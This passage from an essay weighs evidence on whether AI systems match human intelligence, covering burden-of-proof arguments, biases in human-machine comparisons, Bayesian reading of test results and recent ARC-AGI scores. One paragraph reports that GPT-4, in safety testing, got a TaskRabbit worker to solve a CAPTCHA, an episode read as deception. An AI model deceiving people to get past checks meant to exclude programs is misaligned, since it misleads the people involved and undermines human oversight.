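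None of these figures limits what a machine can do. A lorry uses much more energy than a cyclist and carries loads that no cyclist could. High energy use makes AI more expensive and more harmful to the environment, and could slow its development if companies can't get enough electricity. It would rule out a machine as capable as people only if such a machine needed more power than anyone could supply.

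The brain proves that human-level thinking can run on 20 watts, so engineers have reason to look for more efficient designs. How the brain's efficiency compares with that of today's chips depends on how much computing it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which an H100 can perform using up to 700 watts, or 35 times the brain's power. If the right figure is 10¹⁷, matching the brain would take a hundred H100s and up to 70,000 watts. If it is 10¹³, hardware as efficient as an H100 would need only about 7 watts, less than the brain uses.

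## Who has to prove what when people and machines are compared?

Neuron counts, measurements of brain alignment and estimates of the brain's computing speed haven't settled whether machines will match people, so people often argue about who should have to supply more evidence. Those who expect AI to match people challenge critics to say exactly what "magic" a machine is missing if it can't really think. Critics reply that the other side must show that nothing is missing. The burden of proof matters because whoever has it loses when neither side has good evidence.

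In February 2026, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argued in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* that AI tools give all the signs of intelligence, so critics who say the tools don't understand have to support that claim. He asked for a clear experiment in which people succeed and the tools fail.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a reason for putting the burden of proof on a machine's defenders, based on the difference between performance (what a system does on a test) and competence (what it is able to do). According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, Brooks thinks that when a person performs one sophisticated task, we can assume they can do many others, but we can't assume this about a machine. A student who writes a good essay on the French Revolution can almost certainly follow a recipe too, whereas Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. If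 Brooks is right, it isn't a double standard to require that more abilities be tested in a machine than in a person.

### Three rules for assigning the burden

The simplest rule is that whoever asserts something has to support it. "Machines will equal people" and "machines never will" are both assertions, so both sides have something to prove for each of the five claims. Only someone who says they don't know has nothing to prove. Under this rule, nobody can establish that AI is intelligent by saying "prove me wrong." Meyer appeals to Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses, but a critic could just as well propose that AI is not intelligent and challenge Meyer to refute that. A hypothesis gains support by surviving tests it could have failed, no matter who proposed it first.

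People can also assign the burden of proof to whoever departs from the better-supported starting point, or prior. Someone who claims to have built a perpetual motion machine has more to prove than someone who doubts it, although both are asserting something. This rule favours those who claim that a machine equal to people is possible in principle. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that many aspects of thinking have turned out to be computable and that no generally accepted argument shows that any essential aspect is not, though he sets conscious experience aside as a possible exception. But this prior is little help in judging when anyone will build such a machine, or whether today's networks are the way to do it.

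In criminal courts, the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt because most people consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If we applied this rule to AI, whichever side would do more harm by being wrong would need more evidence. The rule is for deciding what to do while the answer is uncertain, since a claim doesn't become less likely just because believing it would be dangerous.

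| Claim | Who departs from the better-supported prior? | Whose mistake would cost more? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible in principle | Whoever denies it | Neither side's, since few decisions depend on this claim alone |
| 2. Engineers can build it | Whoever says they never will, though the evidence from evolution is only moderate | Whoever says never, if governments then fail to prepare |
| 3. Today's kind of network is enough | Neither side, clearly | An investor loses more by wrongly saying yes, a safety regulator by wrongly saying no |
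| 4. A stated amount of computing or date | Whoever gives a precise figure, including "not before 2060" | Whoever gives a late date, if preparing early is cheap |
| 5. Already here | Whoever says yes, until tests cover enough of what people do | Whoever says yes when deciding whether to rely on a machine; whoever says no when deciding whether to guard against it |

The last row shows why people talk past each other about existing systems. A hospital considering replacing its doctors with a model should demand strong evidence that the model is competent, while a laboratory deciding whether to restrict the same model should demand strong evidence that it isn't. These demands are consistent, but neither institution can cite the other's standard as proof of what the model can do.

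### The case that machines face unfair standards

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that many critics have set a standard no machine could meet. The trap, as he describes it, is to define real intelligence so that a particular candidate can't qualify, then dismiss anything impressive it does as imitation.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, whom slave traders took from West Africa to Boston as a child in 1761. By her teens she was writing accomplished English poetry. Gilestro writes that Boston printers refused to publish it in 1772 because they didn't believe an African woman could have written it, and that eighteen prominent men questioned her before vouching that she wrote it. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her as a poet, calling her poems "below the dignity of criticism". That sounds like a judgement of their quality, so Jefferson fits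 the pattern less neatly than the printers do. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, and that he is comparing only the reasoning.

Gilestro offers a checklist for spotting the trap. Its most useful questions are what evidence would change the critic's mind, whether the critic would apply the same standard to people, and whether the standard changed after a machine met it. He applies them to a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, which compared how well language models and people judge the reliability of news sites. The models agreed with expert ratings on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites, while non-experts did no better than chance. Loru's group still warned that the models produced an illusion of knowledge, because they relied on associations between words. If people had scored 90 percent and the models 50, few readers would have concluded that the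 people only seemed to have judgement.

But Loru and colleagues may have had a reasonable worry that a model could do well because its training text discussed those particular sites, in which case it might do badly on new ones. Objections of this kind are often testable, although Gilestro calls them unfalsifiable because a critic can always say that the answer was somewhere in the training data. A researcher can test the model on sites that appeared after its training ended. Gilestro also describes a 2026 project in which an AI system attempted 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems and found five solutions that seemed to be new. The researchers then read its reasoning for signs that it had retrieved the solutions from the literature.

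His complaint about moving goalposts also needs a qualification, because people are sometimes right to drop a test. Many people once treated chess, Go and conversation as tests of intelligence, then stopped when a machine passed. Deep Blue showed in 1997 that a narrow machine could beat the world chess champion, which until then could reasonably have been thought to require general intelligence. But it would be unfair to keep rejecting tests without ever naming one that would count.

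Gilestro concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that something is missing. If a system shows every functional sign of understanding, he says, the simplest explanation is that it understands. This is a strong argument against a critic who accepts that a machine can do everything people can do but still denies that it is intelligent. It doesn't support the fifth claim, because that dispute is about whether any existing machine shows every sign.

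### Which people are the machines up against?

Critics can also underrate machines or animals by judging them against an inflated idea of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation". He finds it in four common criticisms of neural networks: they need too much data, tiny changes to an image can fool them, nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and they find ways to get a reward without solving the problem. He replies that people also learn from more examples than they realise, make decisions they can't explain, and chase rewards in ways that defeat the purpose.

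Buckner's reply about data narrows the gap between people and networks but doesn't clearly close it. AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself. Buckner estimates that its opponent, Lee Sedol, had played at most 50,000 in his life, so Lee would have had to learn as much from each game as AlphaGo did from 2,000. Buckner doesn't claim that his replies show networks to be intelligent. He leaves open whether they can combine ideas in new ways, apply what they learn to very different tasks, or tell causes from correlations, which are the abilities that matter most to the third and fifth claims.

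Linguists usually treat people's grammatical slips as unimportant, since someone who says "I swimmed" still knows English. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may expect a network to make almost no errors before they credit it with the same knowledge. Researchers need a good reason to discount errors made by people but count the same kinds of errors against machines.

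The comparison can be unfair to people too. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a study that took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum and compared doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. Raters considered 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 percent of the doctors'. Collins argues that the weak human performance in such comparisons may be more striking than the machine's strength. A doctor answering strangers on the internet may write less, and less carefully, than one treating a patient.

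Rapaport describes something similar in the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and decides whether the other party is a person. A "credulous" judge has an ordinary chat and compares the machine with ordinary people. An "incredulous" judge questions the machine like an examiner and compares it with an ideal person who has every feature that experts associate with intelligence. The same machine can pass with one judge and fail with the other, so anyone who reports that a machine has reached "human level" needs to say which humans it was compared with and how hard those humans were trying.

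### Failing for the wrong reason

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers are rightly careful about machines that succeed without competence, but not careful enough about machines that fail despite having it. An obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested can cause such a failure, and they call overlooking this possibility auxiliary oversight.

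A researcher can test a model's grammar by showing it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and asking which is better, or by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better on the probability measure. The question adds a task, judging sentences explicitly, that someone can fail while still knowing the grammar. In another study, people did better than language models on difficult nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen later gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

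A model may also need more steps to work something out. Many models can solve problems by writing out intermediate steps when they would fail if they had to answer at once, just as someone who can't multiply two large numbers in their head may manage easily with pencil and paper. Two processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Researchers have found small networks that had learned a general method for an arithmetic task but still gave wrong answers because memorised examples interfered with it.

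Someone determined to defend a model could use obstacles like these to excuse any failure. For example, after Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse on letter puzzles with scrambled alphabets, Webb and colleagues replied that those puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. That defence is fair only if the models succeed once they have the tool, which can be tested. It also supports only claims about analogy, because a machine that can do all the mental work people can do must be able to count, or at least know when to use a tool for it.

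Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it doesn't exercise it in the human way. They would say that a network can add if it has learned a general method, however strange, but not if it looks up memorised sums. Claude's two-pathway method for adding 36 and 59 could therefore count as real addition if it works on sums the model has never seen.

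### Seeing minds that are not there

People also make the opposite mistake of crediting machines with understanding they lack. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Some users became attached to it and talked as though it understood them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller cite this as a reason to take extra care when testing whether machines understand language, since people readily find meaning in fluent text.

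The philosopher Bruce Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, reads such critics as saying that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is some theoretical reason to think the machine could have it. For Bender and Koller, that reason would be grounding, a connection between the machine's words and the things they refer to. On this view, a good conversation with a machine that lacks grounding should not change our opinion of it.

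Rushing accepts that people over-attribute minds, but he shows that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a machine understands language, and follows the rule by staying at 30 percent whether it passes or fails a test. They also think that grounding and passing both make understanding more likely:

| Chance that the machine understands | If it passes | If it fails |
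|---|---|---|
| With grounding | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Without grounding | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If *g* is the chance that the machine has grounding, then after a pass

0.9*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.3

which makes *g* about 0.14. After a failure, the equation is 0.7*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*) = 0.3, and *g* is about 0.33. So the person has to believe that a machine is more likely to have grounding if it *fails* the test. In Rushing's example, a dustbin would become a better candidate for grounding after failing to answer a question.

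This refutes the idea that behaviour never counts by itself, but a critic can still claim that it counts for little. Rushing thinks this weaker claim has the same problem unless sophisticated behaviour is very common. A critic can reasonably accept that fluent conversation is very common. Developers train thousands of programs on human writing, and nearly all of them can hold a pleasant conversation, whatever else they can do. A pleasant conversation is therefore weak evidence of which programs can reason, and harder tests provide better evidence.

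In safety testing, it matters if people read too much or too little into a model's behaviour. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs. Many people took this as evidence that the model could deceive someone on its own initiative. According to Rushing, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected that testers had given it a great deal of help. If she is right, the episode is weak evidence of independent deception. But a tester who refused to treat any behaviour as evidence could miss a deceptive model.

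### What a fair comparison requires

Psychologists had to deal with both mistakes long before language models existed, because infants and animals can't explain what they know. When researchers put on a puppet show for babies, the babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but that may just be because they have poor control of their hands.

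In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that machines deserve the same care. He draws three guidelines from research on vision.

- **Give the machine human limits.** A network that mistakes an altered panda for a gibbon may be picking up details too fine for human eyes. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues therefore made networks view altered pictures through a model of the human retina. To make those networks call a cat a dog, the alterations had to add visible dog-like features, and people who saw the pictures briefly often said "dog" too.
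- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't say that it is nothing in particular. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Sometimes use different tests.** When researchers cropped photographs ever more tightly, people's accuracy collapsed suddenly at a certain size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the crops were ones that suited people. With crops that suited networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

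Fair tests can confirm a difference too. The chimpanzee Nim could sign without a human voice, but he never mastered the grammar. Firestone's example from AI is a study in which nine image-recognition networks judged whether two shapes were the same. The networks did no better than chance, or barely better, at a task people find trivial. They chose between the same two answers as people did, and difficulty making out the shapes didn't explain the result. Firestone took this as a sign of a real difference between people and those networks, though other networks may not have the same weakness.

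Removing obstacles helps show whether a machine has an ability, but it may not show how the machine will perform in a job. A model that can understand a contract but misreads it whenever the formatting is unusual is risky to use for legal work. The fifth claim is about abilities as broad and dependable as a person's, so it requires good performance under ordinary conditions as well as competence under ideal ones.

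### How much should a passed test count?

As with brain alignment, the strength of the evidence depends on how often a machine would pass without the ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model can reason about unfamiliar problems. The model then passes a well-known public test. A model with the ability would pass 90 percent of the time, but one without it would still pass 30 percent of the time, because it might have seen similar questions or found a shortcut. Then

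P(able, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Now suppose the questions are new and secret, so a model without the ability would pass only 5 percent of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82. The model did equally well on both tests, but the second result is much better evidence that it has the ability.

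| Test | Chance of passing if able | Chance of passing if not | Probability of ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Unseen questions | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Unseen questions in an awkward format | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

In the last row, an irrelevant difficulty makes an able model fail half the time, so a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also says that a single pass or failure doesn't prove whether a model has a capacity.

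Anyone who would lower their estimate after a machine fails a test has to raise it after a pass, so they can't consistently treat failures as proof that the machine can't think and dismiss its successes. As Rushing explains, the two possible new estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, have to average out to the old one. Before the public test, the model has a 42 percent chance of passing, which would raise the estimate to 0.43, and a 58 percent chance of failing, which would lower it to 0.03. The weighted average, 0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.03, is about 0.2, the estimate before the test.

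Two people can agree on all the evidence and still reasonably make opposite decisions, because the decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that relying on an incompetent model would do 20 times as much harm as failing to use a competent one. Relying on it is then justified only if the probability of competence is above 20/21, or about 95 percent, so even 0.82 is too low. If the ability is dangerous, and missing it would do 20 times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions, the precautions are worthwhile above 1/21, or about 5 percent, so 0.43 is more than enough.

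### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego. They wrote that "the evidence is clear" that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their conclusion is close to the fifth claim.

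According to Erika Johnson, writing for their university, they began by removing requirements that people don't meet either, namely perfection, mastery of every subject and revolutionary discoveries on demand. Intelligence also doesn't need a human kind of brain. It doesn't need an active body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Chen and his co-authors then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, for which they cite a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The next is expert performance, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is making a major scientific breakthrough. They think that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude almost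 all people.

The philosopher Edward Feser replied to the comment in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. The comment started from the premise that a system has general intelligence if it "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Feser has three objections to this as a definition. It is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". It is too broad, because it doesn't separate intelligence from a good imitation of it. And it describes what intelligent beings can do, such as mathematics and science, but not what intelligence is. He would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into statements and reason logically from one to another.

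Chen's group could easily address the worry about circularity by listing the tasks. Their choice of tasks would matter a great deal, because a model could do well on examinations and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job over six months, which many people can do. The comment is right that critics shouldn't demand instant learning, but it is fair to ask for ordinary learning.

Feser's distinction between intelligence and imitation depends on an analogy with stage magic. We know that a conjuror's tricks aren't magic, however convincing they are, because sleight of hand couldn't produce magic. Feser argues that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The analogy works only if understanding, like magic, is something a mechanical method can't produce, and Feser and Chen disagree about that. Some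 simulations also do what they simulate, as when a program that simulates a calculator adds two numbers.

Like Searle's Chinese room, Feser's argument puts no limit on what machines can *do*, so it doesn't count against the fifth claim. He says improvements would only make the simulation more convincing, so he would presumably consider even a machine that could do every job a person can to be a simulation.

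*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, objects that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many people now use the second phrase for a machine that could replace most human workers. A reader could accept that current models have some general intelligence and still deny that they could replace most workers.

### Measuring instead of arguing by analogy

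Meyer's request for an experiment in which people succeed and machines fail was soon answered. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI model scored 0.5 percent.

The foundation's tests grew out of the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that most AI benchmarks measured skill at particular tasks and not the ability to handle new ones. In an earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

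Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The right score depends on the question. The foundation uses 62.7 percent to compare models, because it gives every model the same software. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do has good reason to look at the higher score, much as a maths teacher might let a student use paper. The extra software would make the comparison unfair if it worked out part of the answer. If it only helps the model keep track of its own work, it removes the kind of obstacle described by Firestone and by Millière and Rathkopf.

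In 2018 Gary Marcus argued that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data but fail on truly new ones. A score of 95 percent on unfamiliar grid puzzles is strong evidence against that prediction in its general form, though networks may still generalise less well than people in other areas. Bender and Koller predicted in 2020 that a system trained only on text, with no connection to the world, would fail a sensitive enough test. They suggested, for example, asking it questions about photographs or having it work out what a new computer program does. Current models can often do both, but their developers also trained them on images and let them run programs, so their success doesn't refute a prediction about systems trained only on text.

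Someone who thought in 2025 that networks couldn't solve ARC-AGI-2 because they lack some feature of the brain would now have to explain how Astra solves it. They might find that the feature isn't necessary, or that the network has a substitute. Anyone who argued from brain alignment that networks would succeed no longer needs that argument for these puzzles. For untested tasks, both sides still have to rely on less direct evidence.

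The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and a high score on its games is far from enough to show that. The games are short and have clear goals, whereas much of people's work takes months and involves deciding what the goal should be. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones. The games are then less new to the model than to a person who has never seen anything like them, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an entirely new kind of problem.
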